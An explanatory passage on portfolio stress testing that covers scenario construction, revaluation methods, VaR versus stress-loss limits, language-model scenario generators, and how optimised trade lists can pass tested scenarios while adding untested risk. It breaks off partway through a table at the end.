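If a scenario describes the economy instead of markets, someone also has to decide how far shares fall when, for example, growth drops by three percentage points. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2026) assumes these links rather than estimating them. The results are sensitive to such choices. When Soleimani shifted the assumed starting level of interest rates by one percentage point, the main measure of stressed losses changed by about 6%.

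Another common error is to hold the factors that a scenario leaves out at today's values. Most programs do this, but in practice those factors tend to move as well. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (Cai, Haugh and Li, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using a simulated stock index that depends on oil prices, interest rates and credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier companies pay). The portfolio in the example has sold one call option, worth $44.20, on the index. A call gives its buyer the right to buy the index at a fixed price, so the seller loses when the index rises.

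In one scenario, interest rates rise by 0.3 percentage points and oil doesn't move. The standard calculation holds credit spreads constant and gives a gain of $3. But in this simulated market, higher rates tend to come with narrower spreads, which push the index up. Setting spreads to their expected value turns the gain into a loss of $15.40. Averaging over everything that remains uncertain raises the expected loss to $18.04, because the seller loses more from a rise in the index than they gain from an equal fall. Across all the scenarios, adjusting the spreads changed the result by up to $44, and averaging changed it by between $1 and $3.20.

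Actual outcomes can differ widely from the average, even when the average is correct. Cai and colleagues also simulated a portfolio that had bought $100 of put options and sold calls. The standard method's typical error in predicting the next day's gain or loss was $9.25, compared with $8.59 for a method given the true rules of the simulated market. For a portfolio like this, a stress loss just under the limit is weak evidence that the actual loss would stay under it.

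Extreme scenarios seldom happen, but any firm could test its loss model on ordinary daily market moves. It would take yesterday's portfolio, apply today's actual moves in the stressed factors, and compare the predicted gain or loss with the real one. This won't show how the model performs in a crash, but it should reveal a wrong beta or a missing factor.

### Sensitivities and full revaluation

For a bond or an option, the program has to convert a change in interest rates or share prices into a change in value. It can use either sensitivities, which measure how the value responds to a small move, or full revaluation, which recalculates the value by putting the scenario's prices and rates into a pricing model.

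Duration, the usual sensitivity for bonds, is roughly the percentage of its value that a bond loses when its yield rises by one percentage point. A 20-year bond that pays no interest before maturity and yields 2% has a duration of 19.6. If its yield rises to 4%, duration predicts a loss of 39.2%, but the price actually falls by 32.2%. Duration overstates the loss because it treats the relationship between price and yield as a straight line, when it is actually a curve. Adding a second-order term for the curvature gives an estimated loss of 31.1%.

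For options, the first-order sensitivity is delta and the second-order one is gamma, which measures how quickly delta changes. For a share that moves by ΔS, the estimate is

change in value ≈ delta × ΔS + ½ × gamma × (ΔS)².

Delta alone is accurate for small moves. *P vs NP Problem in Portfolio Optimization* (2026) priced a set of call options for a 1% move in the share, and the error was between 0.01% and 0.11% of the option's price. But delta alone omits the gamma term, which grows with the square of the move and so is 1,600 times as large for a 40% move as for a 1% move.

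Delta can understate the loss on a sold put in a stress test. For example, a fund sells a put that gives the buyer the right to sell it a share for $100, the share's current price. The delta is about 0.5, so if the share falls by 40% to $60, delta predicts a loss of $20. But if the share is still at $60 at expiry, the fund must pay $100 for it, a loss of $40 before counting the premium the fund received. If the option had three months left when it was sold and the share's volatility was 20% a year, the premium would be about $4, so the net loss would be about $36. Full revaluation immediately after the fall gives almost the same loss.

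Adding gamma makes the estimated loss too high. Gamma is about 0.04 for this option, which adds ½ × 0.04 × 40², or $32, and brings the estimate to $52. The formula assumes that gamma stays constant, but gamma is close to zero once the share is far below $100, because the put then moves almost dollar for dollar with the share.

Now suppose that the example fund keeps its current holdings and sells puts on 300,000 such shares. In Scenario A, the method decides whether the list passes:

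| Method | Loss per share | Fund's stress loss in A | Result at the 25% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | $20 | 23.5% | Pass |
| Delta and gamma | $52 | 33.1% | Fail |
| Full revaluation | $36 | 28.3% | Fail |

Sensitivities can also be wrong from the start. *Failure of Fourier pricing techniques to approximate the Greeks* (2023) used delta and gamma to calculate the VaR of a portfolio with an option that pays a fixed amount if a share falls below a set price. The calculation took as little as 0.2 seconds and came close to full revaluation when the sensitivities were right. With sensitivities from three widely used pricing techniques that handle this option badly, the VaR was too low by a factor of about 3 in one market model and 20 to 2,000 in another.

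Full revaluation avoids the errors of a straight line or a simple curve, but its accuracy still depends on its inputs. Suppose the fund had sold a three-month put with a strike price of $60 instead of $100. After the 40% fall, the put is worth $2.40 if volatility is still 20%, but about $7.20 if volatility has risen to 60%, as could easily happen in a crash. If the scenario doesn't specify volatility and the program leaves it unchanged, the program understates the cost by two-thirds.

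### How long does revaluation take?

Plain shares and bonds take hardly any time to revalue. Complicated derivatives can be slow to revalue because pricing one may require simulating millions of market paths. *Fast, Reliable, and Error-Bounded Option Pricing with Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a precise simulation took about 48 seconds to price 128 options on one asset. Repeating that for 20 scenarios would take about 16 minutes, which is acceptable for a table that the firm prepares overnight but too slow when an agent proposes an option that isn't in the table. A neural network trained beforehand on such simulations priced the same options in about 0.1 milliseconds.

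An approximation can also be built without a neural network. Zeron-Medina Laris and Ruiz (2019), in *Denting the FRTB IMA computational challenge via Orthogonal Chebyshev Sliding Technique*, tested one in a large bank's systems. They reduced hundreds of interest rates and volatilities to a few combinations that explained most of their past movement. The bank's slow pricing model then valued each contract at five points along each combination, and a polynomial estimated its value at other points.

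For swaptions, which are options on interest-rate swaps, they compared the resulting expected shortfall with full revaluation over 3,108 scenarios:

| Combinations kept | Pricings per swaption | Error in expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 50 | 68.47% |
| 20 | about 100 | 3.75% |
| 30 | about 150 | 0.36% |
| 50 | about 250 | 1.41% |

Thirty combinations avoided 95% of the pricings with almost no loss of accuracy. Ten avoided 98% but gave a useless answer because they left out too much of the market's movement, not because of the polynomial. Plain swaps were much easier to approximate, with only three combinations giving an error of 2.2%. A firm therefore has to compare the approximation with full revaluation for each type of product before relying on it in a pre-trade check.

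These savings depend on having thousands of scenarios. The approximation needs about 100 pricings for a swaption regardless of the number of scenarios, so a firm with 20 scenarios would do better to reprice the swaption in each one.

Sui describes a method that still guarantees accuracy. For many options, the option's price plotted against the share price is a curve that bends upwards. A straight line between two known points on the curve lies above it, and lines extended beyond other pairs of points lie below it. A few exact prices therefore give a highest and lowest possible value for every scenario, and the program fully reprices only the scenarios where the gap between the two matters. On six simulated portfolios with American options, which the holder can exercise early, the method matched full revaluation to within rounding error. It doesn't cover options on several assets or options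 that lapse when the price crosses a barrier.

The same bounds would also work for a stress-loss limit. If the highest possible loss is below 25%, the list passes without further pricing. In an earlier pilot, Sui found that the approach was worthwhile only for one-off what-if questions and was slower than the alternatives for a long series of them. It therefore suits checking a single final list, but a stored table would be better for an optimiser comparing thousands of lists.

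### What a price shock leaves out

The formula applies all the price changes at once to fixed holdings. In a real crisis, a fund may have to sell assets or find cash, and the proposed trades can make this harder without changing the stress loss.

After Scenario A, the example fund would be worth $73.5m if it had made the trades. Its cash and Treasuries, which it can sell quickly, would be worth $22.25m, compared with $39.5m without the trades. The 26.5% stress loss includes the extra $9m the fund would lose by making the trades, but doesn't show that it would also have $17.25m less in assets it can sell quickly.

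This becomes important if investors ask for their money back. Suppose they redeem a fifth of the fund, or $14.7m. If the fund pays them entirely from cash and Treasuries, equities rise from 51% to 64% of what is left, just below the 65% limit, and the remaining investors own a riskier fund during a crash. If the fund instead sells its $13.5m of corporate bonds at 5% below their quoted price, it loses another $0.7m.

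A program can add selling costs to the stress loss by assuming how much of each holding the fund will sell and at what discount. Larger sales usually require larger discounts, so doubling a holding usually more than doubles its selling cost. The program has to calculate selling costs separately because the scenario table works only for losses proportional to the holding.

Derivatives can also lead to margin calls, which are demands for cash to cover losses. If the fund keeps its Treasuries and gains its extra $15m of technology exposure through a total return swap, as in the previous section, it loses 24.25% in Scenario A, ignoring interest. The gain on the Treasuries it kept reduces the loss, which is within the limit. But the fund owes the bank $6.75m on the swap and has only $5m in cash, so it may have to sell assets within a day or two. In Scenario B, the swap takes the loss to 27.5%,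 which breaches the limit.

Other investors will be selling too. *Multiplicative Contractions, Additive Recoveries* (2026) models financial firms that must keep their VaR below a limit. Their permitted exposure is proportional to their capital and inversely proportional to market volatility, so it falls by 60% if volatility doubles while losses reduce their capital by 20%. Their sales can push prices down further, which a scenario that specifies only the initial shock would miss. A scenario that replays 2008 prices already includes that year's forced selling, so adding a large extra loss for it would count some of the damage twice.

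Testing these problems one at a time and adding up the losses can understate the total. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) stressed a trading model's forecasts, market volatility and liquidity, separately and together. Together they caused a far larger loss than any one did alone, because the problems made one another worse. For example, a fund may have to sell to meet a margin call just after the discount has tripled.

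### Would a VaR limit have caught the same list?

Firms usually estimate VaR and expected shortfall from recent prices. Suppose recent data put the example fund's volatility at 9% a year without the trades and 12% with them. If returns follow a normal distribution, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure, as a share of the fund | Without the trades | After the trades |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in Scenario A | 17.5% | 26.5% |
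| Loss in Scenario B | 22.55% | 23.0% |
| VaR, 20 trading days, 99% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| Expected shortfall, 20 trading days, 99% | 6.8% | 9.0% |

Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts New Regulatory Framework for Use of Derivatives by Registered Funds* describes a US rule that limits the VaR of some funds using derivatives to 20% of their net assets. The example fund would be far below that limit with or without the trades, so the trade list would pass the VaR limit even though it fails the stress-loss limit.

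Replacing VaR with expected shortfall would change little for this fund. Traccucci, Dumontier and colleagues (2019), in *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios*, note that the two measures are proportional when a portfolio contains no options and returns are normally distributed. Both rise by a third here because volatility does. Neither measure shows that the trades matter a great deal in a crisis like 2008 but hardly at all in one like 2022. As Traccucci and colleagues point out, VaR gives a loss without a clearly identified scenario, so a manager can't tell from it what to hedge against.

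VaR limits also tend to take effect late. If volatility tripled during a crash, the fund's VaR would rise from 7.9% to 23.6% and exceed the 20% limit without any new trades. The fund would then have to cut risk when prices were already low. Its loss in Scenario A doesn't depend on recent volatility, so a stress-loss limit is as strict in calm markets as in turbulent ones.

VaR has the advantages of coming with a probability and covering every kind of market move in the data, including combinations that nobody thought to write down as a scenario. But it can miss rare, large losses. Suppose two portfolio managers at a firm hold one position each, and each position independently has a 0.8% chance of losing $10m and otherwise loses nothing. At the 99% level, each manager would report a VaR of zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. Together the positions have about a 1.6% chance of losing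 at least $10m, so their combined VaR is $10m.

Expected shortfall includes such losses. A firm can calculate it from the scenario table by using past days as scenarios. With 500 equally likely days, expected shortfall at the 97.5% level is the average loss over the worst 12.5 days, with the thirteenth-worst day counting half. The program multiplies the same kind of table by the same holdings and sorts the results, so a firm can apply both limits to every list with almost no extra computation.

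## Where do the scenarios come from, and can a language model write them?

The example list breaches the 25% loss limit because equities fall by 40% in Scenario A and Treasuries rise by only 15%. The list might have passed with different numbers. A firm can copy such numbers from a past crisis, derive them from an imagined event, or generate them with a model.

### Replaying a past crisis

A historical scenario applies the market moves between two past dates to today's holdings. These five episodes are standard choices:

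| Episode | Dates | S&P 500 | Ten-year Treasury yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday | 16–19 October 1987 | −20.5% | Fell by more than half a point the next day |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers | 12 September–20 November 2008 | −39.9% | 3.7% to 3.1% |
| Covid-19 | 19 February–23 March 2020 | −33.9% | 1.6% to 0.8% |
| Inflation and rate rises | 3 January–12 October 2022 | −25.4% | 1.6% to 3.9% |
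| US tariff announcement | 2–8 April 2025 | −12.1% | 4.2% to 4.3% |

Changing a scenario's dates can reverse the result for bonds. From 19 February to 9 March 2020, the S&P 500 fell by 18.9% and the ten-year yield dropped from 1.56% to 0.54%, so a ten-year Treasury gained about 10%. Over the next seven trading days, the index fell by another 12.7%, but the yield rose to 1.18% because investors were selling Treasuries too, and the bond lost about 6%. A firm could reasonably store both periods as separate scenarios. If it combined the lowest yield, from 9 March, with the lowest share prices, from 23 March, it would be testing market conditions that never occurred together.

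The firm also has to decide whether to replay a past move as a difference or as a ratio. In 2022 the ten-year yield rose by 2.3 percentage points, which multiplied it by 2.4. Starting from a yield of 5%, the difference gives 7.3% and the ratio gives 12%. A new ten-year bond with a 5% coupon would lose about 16% of its value if yields rose to 7.3%, and about 40% if they rose to 12%. The convention is to use ratios for share prices, currencies and commodities, and differences for yields. Differences can cause problems when yields are very low, since a one-point fall from 0.5% makes the yield negative.

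Some of today's holdings have no returns from the crisis. A technology company that listed in 2021, for example, needs a stand-in for its 2008 return, such as the sector's return multiplied by the company's beta. If the sector fell by 45% and the beta is 1.5, the stand-in is a 67.5% loss. The firm can also store the crisis as shocks to general factors and use a factor model to calculate each security's return. *Exposing vulnerabilities with a multi asset class risk system* (2017) does this for episodes including the Asian and Russian crises of the 1990s.

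Dropping the dates with missing data can remove a crisis from the sample. Soleimani wanted to estimate how 13 exchange-traded funds move together under stress, using 741 trading days from 2007–09, 2020 and 2022. One of them, a real estate fund, had existed only since October 2015. Keeping only the days on which all 13 traded would have left 281 days, none of them from the financial crisis. Soleimani instead estimated how each pair of funds moved together from all the days on which both traded, and averaged the result with the estimate from the 281 days. In this case the choice changed the results by less than 0.2%, but a firm can't know that without trying both methods.

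The market shock of 2026 is harder to replay because it has no obvious end date. The war with Iran began in February. Choe (2026), in *US stocks slip after oil prices and the bond market crank up*, reported that by 15 September Brent crude had reached about $107 a barrel, up from $72 in early July. The ten-year Treasury yield had just passed 5% for the first time since 2023. Some researchers have used an invented version instead. *Forward-Looking Stress Testing Under Macro Scenarios* (2026) applies a "West Asia War" scenario to a portfolio of seven market indices, along with scenarios for climate damage and a collapse in AI shares.

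Replays have a great advantage: nobody can call them impossible. But they cover few events, and each has a fixed severity. They also assume that markets will move together as they did at the time. In late 2021, a firm that relied on replays of 1987, 2008 and 2020, using the dates in the table, would have seen Treasury yields fall in every scenario. It would have had no scenario like 2022, when shares and bonds fell together for most of the year.

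### From a story to a few shocks

An invented scenario usually starts with a story, such as a central bank raising interest rates until the economy shrinks. People turn the story into moves in a few major markets, and a statistical model estimates how other markets would move in response.

The Federal Reserve's *Global Market Shock Component* (2025) describes how the US central bank creates scenarios for its annual test of banks with large trading businesses. Staff write several stories and express each one through eight primary factors: the S&P 500, a corporate credit spread, the ten-year Treasury yield, its gap over the three-month yield, the dollar–euro exchange rate, and the prices of energy, gold and other metals. Regressions then produce about 100 secondary factors, and further models produce the remaining thousands of factors.

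Most secondary factors depend on a primary factor from the same market. Municipal bonds instead depend on both the credit spread and the S&P 500, because the spread alone could not produce severe enough losses in an episode like the pandemic.

The Federal Reserve also defines the adjectives in its stories numerically. For a fall, "large" means between the 1st and 5th percentiles of past moves, "severe" means between the 1st percentile and the worst on record, and "unprecedented" means worse than any on record. This makes the stories comparable, but the most severe categories are based on very little data. Twenty-five years contain 300 separate months, so only about three lie beyond the 1st percentile.

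Staff may override the models when a shock looks unreasonable, for instance because rates are already close to zero, and independent reviewers check the result. This leaves a lot to judgement, but it's hard to see an alternative, because the models learn from general crises and a story may concern a single region.

The asset manager BlackRock has a similar method, called market-driven scenarios. *BlackRock overhauls scenario analysis approach* reported that the firm added them to its historical tests because of the growing importance of event risk. The firm gathers views from its investors, economists and risk managers. BlackRock's *The making of a market-driven scenario* then sets out five steps, with the example of US interest-rate policy during high inflation:

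1. Staff choose an event that could move markets, in this case the central bank's response to inflation.
2. They describe a few possible outcomes. In one, inflation eases and markets recover part of their losses. In the other, supply problems make inflation worse and a recession follows.
3. They set explicit shocks for the markets most affected and calculate implied shocks for other important markets from historical correlations. If the combination looks implausible, they revise it and repeat the calculation.
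4. They extend the shocks to the remaining factors in BlackRock's risk system, using correlations from a date that suits the story.
5. They apply the finished scenario to portfolios.

The loop in the third step can expose contradictions. Suppose shares and Treasuries fall together in the story, but the staff have shocked only shares and the model implies that Treasuries rise. The staff then have to shock Treasuries too or take correlations from a different date. Choosing the date gives them considerable freedom, since BlackRock usually uses the most recent one but allows an older one.

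BlackRock's *Scenario Tester Methodology* describes a simpler tool that always uses ten years of history. In late 2026, that window includes 2020 and 2022 but not 2008.

### Filling in the other markets

Instead of leaving the other markets unchanged, which *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) also warns against, a firm can give every other factor its expected return, given the shocks:

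E[u | s] = Σ_us × Σ_ss⁻¹ × s.

Here s is the list of shocks and u is the list of returns to fill in. Σ_ss contains the variances and covariances of the shocked factors, and Σ_us contains the covariances between the other factors and the shocked ones. The formula gives the exact expected value if returns are jointly normal with mean zero.

With a single shock, the formula reduces to

expected return = correlation × (volatility of the other factor ÷ volatility of the shocked factor) × shock.

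Suppose equities have a volatility of 20% a year and Treasuries 12%. At a correlation of −0.3, a 40% fall in equities implies a Treasury return of −0.3 × (12 ÷ 20) × −40%, or +7.2%. At a correlation of +0.3, the same fall implies −7.2%.

Keeping Scenario A's other returns, this changes the example fund's stress loss as follows:

| Treasury return in Scenario A | Loss without the trades | Loss after the trades |
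|---|---|---|
| +15%, as originally specified | 17.5% | 26.5% |
| +7.2%, correlation −0.3 | 19.8% | 27.7% |
| −7.2%, correlation +0.3 | 24.2% | 29.8% |

The list fails in all three rows, but if the correlation were above about +0.42, the fund would breach its limit even without trading. The original +15% corresponds to a correlation of about −0.63, so Scenario A is fairly favorable to a fund that holds Treasuries. *Allocating Assets in Climates of Extreme Stress* (2011) used the formula with data from September 2009 and found that a 10% fall in US equities implied a gain of only 1.25% on Treasuries. In proportion, a 40% fall would imply a gain of 5%.

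The inverse matrix matters when a scenario has several shocks. Suppose equities fall by 20% and oil rises by 50%. Oil has a volatility of 40% and correlations of +0.3 with equities and −0.2 with Treasuries, and the correlation between equities and Treasuries is −0.3. Calculating the two effects separately and adding them gives a Treasury return of +0.6%. The full formula gives +1.4% because it accounts for how equities and oil usually move together.

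Even the sign of that answer could be wrong in a war. Oil often rises because the economy is strong, and the correlations mostly reflect such periods. AP's *The bond market swings back to worries and knocks US stocks lower* (August 2026) reported a day when oil prices, inflation and government debt worried bond investors and helped push shares down as well. For a supply-shock scenario, specifying the Treasury move directly would be safer.

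Packham and Woebbeking (2019), in *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress testing*, stress the correlations themselves. Their example is the "London Whale" portfolio, on which JPMorgan lost $6.2bn in 2012, partly because positions that were supposed to hedge each other stopped moving together. A firm can't choose each new correlation independently. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then the correlation between A and C can't be below 0.62.

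Their solution is to calculate each correlation from the differences between two securities, such as maturity or credit quality:

correlation = exp(−(β₁ × difference 1 + β₂ × difference 2 + …)).

Raising the β for credit quality lowers the correlation between safe and risky bonds throughout the portfolio. The formula for filling in missing shocks can then estimate how the other βs would change.

Cai and colleagues propose reporting an interval for the gain or loss in each scenario, because actual results can differ widely from the expected one. One of their methods gives more weight to past days that resemble both the scenario and the current market. Another widens the intervals after a result falls outside them and narrows them after one falls inside. Over time, the intervals contain the result as often as intended on average, but most days are mild, so they could still be too narrow for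 crashes.

### How plausible is an invented scenario?

Czasonis, Kritzman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Scenario Analysis*, judge how likely a scenario is by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination of moves is given past volatilities and correlations. The squared distance is

d² = xᵀ × Σ⁻¹ × x,

where x is the list of moves and Σ is their covariance matrix. A larger value means a less plausible scenario. They also describe how to change a scenario as little as possible until its probability matches the user's view.

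For the equity and Treasury moves in the two example scenarios, with the same volatilities as before, the result depends on the correlation:

| Correlation | d² for Scenario A (like 2008) | d² for Scenario B (like 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 4.5 | 9.6 |
| +0.3 | 7.8 | 6.3 |

A firm that estimated a negative correlation before 2022 would have rated Scenario B as much less plausible than Scenario A, and might have dropped it. The distance helps catch typing errors and strange combinations, but it's a poor reason to reject a scenario designed to test a change in the correlation.

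### Can a language model write the scenario?

Language models seem well suited to writing stories and working out their consequences. Soleimani tested this with two fairly small models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which dates from 2024. Each model received an economic forecast for a G7 country and one of 30 prompts asking for a severe but coherent scenario for the end of 2027. It had to return figures for growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate, with an explanation and a list of vulnerable industries.

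The experiment also varied whether the model received profiles of similar countries and recent news headlines. With seven countries, 30 prompts and four combinations of this extra information, each run produced 840 scenarios. Soleimani ran GPT-5.6-luna twice and Llama once. Automatic checks removed malformed and contradictory answers, leaving 838 scenarios from each GPT-5.6-luna run and 744 from the Llama run, or 2,420 in total.

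Each prompt included a range for how far growth should fall below the forecast. GPT-5.6-luna's average shortfalls were within 0.2 percentage points of the middle of each range, although the prompt included an instruction not to default to the middle. When Soleimani removed the ranges, the average shortfall in the recession scenarios shrank from 3.85 points to 2.20. The model still labelled 95% of these milder scenarios "severe".

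So the severity of the scenarios came mainly from the person who wrote the prompt. All ten of the worst scenarios in the main run came from a single prompt, about a crisis spreading from emerging markets. A firm using such a generator should control changes to the prompt as strictly as changes to the loss limit, because deleting one line can make a trade list look much safer.

Llama's numbers varied more within each severity level, but its arithmetic was unreliable. The models had to report both the new level of each variable and its change from the forecast. In 90% of Llama's accepted scenarios, at least one stated change differed from the correct one by more than half a point. For example, growth might go from +2% to −2% but be listed as falling two points instead of four. GPT-5.6-luna made no such errors. A simple subtraction catches these mistakes, which are hard to notice when reading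 the story.

Differences between countries were also misleading. GPT-5.6-luna gave the United States the largest average shortfall and Italy the smallest, even though it had US output shrinking by 2% and Italian output by 3%. The US shortfall was larger only because the original forecast was 2.1% growth for the United States and 0.5% for Italy.

Soleimani then used a separate language classifier to rate how severe each explanation sounded. For the more severe scenarios, the ratings had little or no relationship with the fall in growth. This is weak evidence because nobody had compared the classifier with expert judgement, but it suggests that a risk committee should review the numbers as well as the explanations.

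The two GPT-5.6-luna runs used identical settings and produced almost the same average results, but only 54% of the growth figures matched exactly. For a pre-trade check, the firm should therefore generate its scenarios once, approve them and store them, for the same reason that it should translate a mandate into code only once.

The study's main limitation is the assumed link between the economy and markets. In Soleimani's central case, equities fall by 3.5% for every percentage point of lost growth, with 2% and 5% as alternatives. For a four-point shortfall, the alternatives give falls of 8% and 20%. If all its equities fell by the same percentage, the example fund would lose $5.2m or $13m on the $65m it holds in equities after the trades. An attempt to estimate the relationship from 43 quarters of US data gave a result with the wrong sign. The size of the losses is therefore little evidence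 of how well the models understand crises.

The finding that extra information hardly mattered is similarly limited, because the design gave that information almost no way to influence the losses. Country profiles had no detectable effect, and news had a small one in some runs. Soleimani also had no expert ratings or actual outcomes to show whether the scenarios were realistic.

GPT-5.6-luna ran with its reasoning setting turned off, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. Those models would probably get the subtraction right, but the experiment can't show whether they would choose a sensible severity without being told.

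For now, it makes sense for people to choose the main shocks and for a language model to suggest stories, vulnerable industries and knock-on effects. Ronald Ratcliffe, who used to lead BlackRock's work on market-driven scenarios, takes a similar view in a discussion published by CeFPro. He expects AI to help analyse unstructured data but considers human judgement critical for calibrating scenarios.

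### Other generators and how researchers test them

Many recent generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data. The survey *Diffusion Models in Finance* (2026) describes one that generates Japanese share prices with a trend and volatility that the user chooses. Another produces returns for exchange-traded funds in different market conditions and passes them to a program that chooses a portfolio with limited expected shortfall.

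*TF-CoDiT* (2026) comes closer to producing scenarios on request. The user describes the market in words, and the model generates prices for Treasury futures. It reproduced real data better than earlier generators. But it may generalise poorly to the rare events a stress test needs, because its training data hardly covers them.

The accuracy of risk estimates from generated data can vary widely between portfolios. *Diffusion Generative Models Meet Compressed Sensing, with Applications to Imaging and Finance* (2025) reduced 126 economic series to six components, trained a diffusion model on them and compared VaR on generated and real data. The two VaR figures differed by at most 0.04 percentage points for a portfolio that balances risk across its holdings, but by about 3.4 points for one with equal amounts in each holding. The example list breaches its loss limit by only 1.5 points, so a 3.4-point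 error could decide whether it passes.

*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) points out that a model can reproduce each factor's behaviour and all the correlations but still generate extreme losses in unrealistic ways. For example, it might produce a 25% loss through a collapse in technology shares alone, whereas real crises hit all shares together. A manager who hedged against the generated crisis would buy the wrong protection.

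A stricter test uses data that was not used to fit the generator. *A Three-Factor Hull-White Scenario Generator for Macro-Financial Stress Forecasting* (2026) combines a model of interest rates with one of the wider economy, partly to avoid paths that pair a sharp rise in rates with implausible inflation. It evaluates both the central forecasts and the calibration of the whole range of outcomes. If a generator is well calibrated, about 5% of actual results fall below its forecast 5th percentile.

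That test works well for moderately bad months, but the worst 1% of months in twenty years of data is only two or three months. A generator could pass the test and still be badly wrong about crashes, so a firm would do better to use generated scenarios alongside historical ones than in place of them.

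## Can a trade list pass every scenario and still add risk?

A trade list can pass every scenario a firm tests and still make the fund riskier. Suppose the example fund has not yet made the technology purchase, and a model proposes buying $7.5m of corporate bonds. To pay for them, the fund would sell $2.625m of broad equities and $2m of Treasuries and spend $2.875m of cash. The firm tests only Scenario A, which resembles 2008, and Scenario B, which resembles 2022. The last column below adds a scenario the firm doesn't test, a credit crisis in which equities fall by 10%, Treasuries gain 5% and corporate bonds fall by 30%.

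| Trade | Change in loss, A | Change in loss, B | Change in loss, credit crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy $7.5m of corporate bonds | +$0.75m | +$1.13m | +$2.25m |
| Sell $2.625m of broad equities | −$1.05m | −$0.53m | −$0.26m |
| Sell $2m of Treasuries | +$0.30m | −$0.60m | +$0.10m |
| Spend $2.875m of cash | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$0** | **$0** | **+$2.09m** |

The stress losses stay at 17.5% in A and 22.55% in B. Cash falls to $2.125m, just above its 2% minimum, and the fund stays well within its other limits on holdings, so the list passes every check. But in the credit crisis the fund would lose 10.1% instead of 8.0%.

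Such trades exist whenever a fund has at least two more instruments than scenarios. A list for this fund consists of five numbers, one for each kind of holding. Purchases must equal sales, which is one equation, and keeping the losses in A and B unchanged adds two more. Five unknowns and three equations leave two free choices, so many lists like this one exist. Another buys $15m of technology and $19.96m of corporate bonds and sells $25.44m of broad equities and $9.52m of Treasuries. It needs no cash, keeps technology at its 25% limit and leaves the losses in A and B unchanged, but it raises the loss in the credit crisis to 13.4%.

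A fund that can trade 2,000 securities and tests 20 scenarios has at least 1,979 independent trades of this kind. Adding scenarios may help less than expected. If a firm calculates every security's return from eight market factors, a thousand scenarios amount to at most eight independent tests of a portfolio of plain shares and bonds. A trade list that leaves all eight factor exposures unchanged does not change any of the thousand losses.

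Most of these trades are harmless, such as swapping one supermarket's shares for another's. They become a problem when something selects the harmful ones.

### Why optimisation selects them

Suppose the model forecasts annual returns of 7% on broad equities, 6% on corporate bonds, 4% on Treasuries and 3% on cash. The first list then adds $100,000 a year to the fund's expected return without changing either stress loss. An optimiser with limits only on A and B would treat this as extra return with no added risk. But corporate bonds pay more than Treasuries partly because they can do badly in a credit crisis. The optimiser therefore raises expected return by taking a risk that the tests leave out, even without any information about the credit crisis.

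The same thing happens when a stress limit is already restricting the portfolio. Alexander and Baptista (2009), in *Stress testing by financial intermediaries*, showed that such limits affect the best portfolio exactly as a change in the securities' expected payoffs would, usually a reduction. For an optimiser that weighs expected return against variance, with one scenario at its limit, the adjustment is

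adjusted return = forecast return + λ × return in the scenario,

where λ is the extra expected return the fund could earn for each unit by which the firm loosened the limit. With Scenario A at its limit and λ at 0.05, the adjusted return is 5% for broad equities, 5.5% for corporate bonds and 4.75% for Treasuries. Corporate bonds have overtaken equities because they lose only 10% in A. They would lose three times as much as equities in the credit crisis, but that scenario isn't in the formula.

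Revising a rejected list until it passes every scenario can also add risk. The $15m technology purchase fails because it loses 26.5% in A. That is the only failure reported to the agent, so it could sensibly respond by also swapping $5m of broad equities for corporate bonds. The loss in A would then drop to exactly 25% and the list would pass, but the loss in the credit crisis would rise from 10.25% to 11.25%.

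### What economic theory predicts

Economists found a similar pattern in VaR limits long before trading agents. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) works out the best strategy for an investor who must keep VaR below a limit. For example, the limit might allow a loss of more than 10% over a year in at most 1% of cases. The investor can buy protection against any particular market outcome, and protection costs most for the worst outcomes.

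In good markets, the investor behaves much as if there were no limit. In moderately bad ones, the investor buys just enough protection to finish with a 10% loss. The investor buys no protection against the worst 1% of cases, because it is most expensive there and the limit restricts only how often losses exceed 10%, not how large they are. Paying for protection in the moderately bad markets also leaves less money for the worst ones, so the worst losses are larger than they would be without the limit. With the values in Basak and Shapiro's charts, their formula leaves the investor with at most 40 cents of each dollar in the worst 1% of cases, compared with at most 45 cents without the limit.

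The limit can also encourage gambling. If the market has fallen and the investor is close to losing more than 10%, their best strategy may be to hold more shares than they would without the limit. A recovery would bring the portfolio back within the limit, while a further fall would not make the breach any worse as measured by VaR.

These results assume that the investor can insure any outcome and trade continuously, and that prices don't jump. The proof that average losses in bad outcomes get larger also assumes constant interest rates, a constant reward for risk, and an investor whose attitude to percentage losses doesn't change with wealth. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added price jumps and found that the investor moves towards insuring every outcome, which reduces the problem. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg modelled the whole market instead of one investor. In their model, VaR limits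 tend to make prices less volatile but in some cases raise the probability of extreme losses.

Basak and Shapiro also tested a limit on the size of losses, measured as the present value of everything the investor loses beyond the 10%. This limit reverses the result, and the investor ends up with more than an unrestricted investor in the worst outcomes. A stress-loss limit falls between the two because it restricts the size of a loss, but only in the scenarios on the list.

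### How much risk can pass a stress test?

Alexander, Baptista and Yan (2011), in *Bank Regulation and Stability*, quantify this using monthly returns from 1982 to 2006. Their investor chooses among Treasury bills, government bonds, corporate bonds and six groups of US shares. The two scenarios are the 1987 crash and the market fall after the September 2001 attacks, the historical events that surveyed banks and securities firms used most often.

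For each level of expected return, they found the portfolio with the lowest expected shortfall and set the limits equal to that portfolio's own VaR or stress losses. They then looked for the riskiest portfolio that had the same expected return and still met the limits. The table gives the monthly expected shortfall at the 99% level for two of the levels they examined, which lie between the risk-free return and the highest return considered:

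| Required expected return | Safest portfolio | Riskiest within the VaR limit | Riskiest within both stress limits |
|---|---|---|---|
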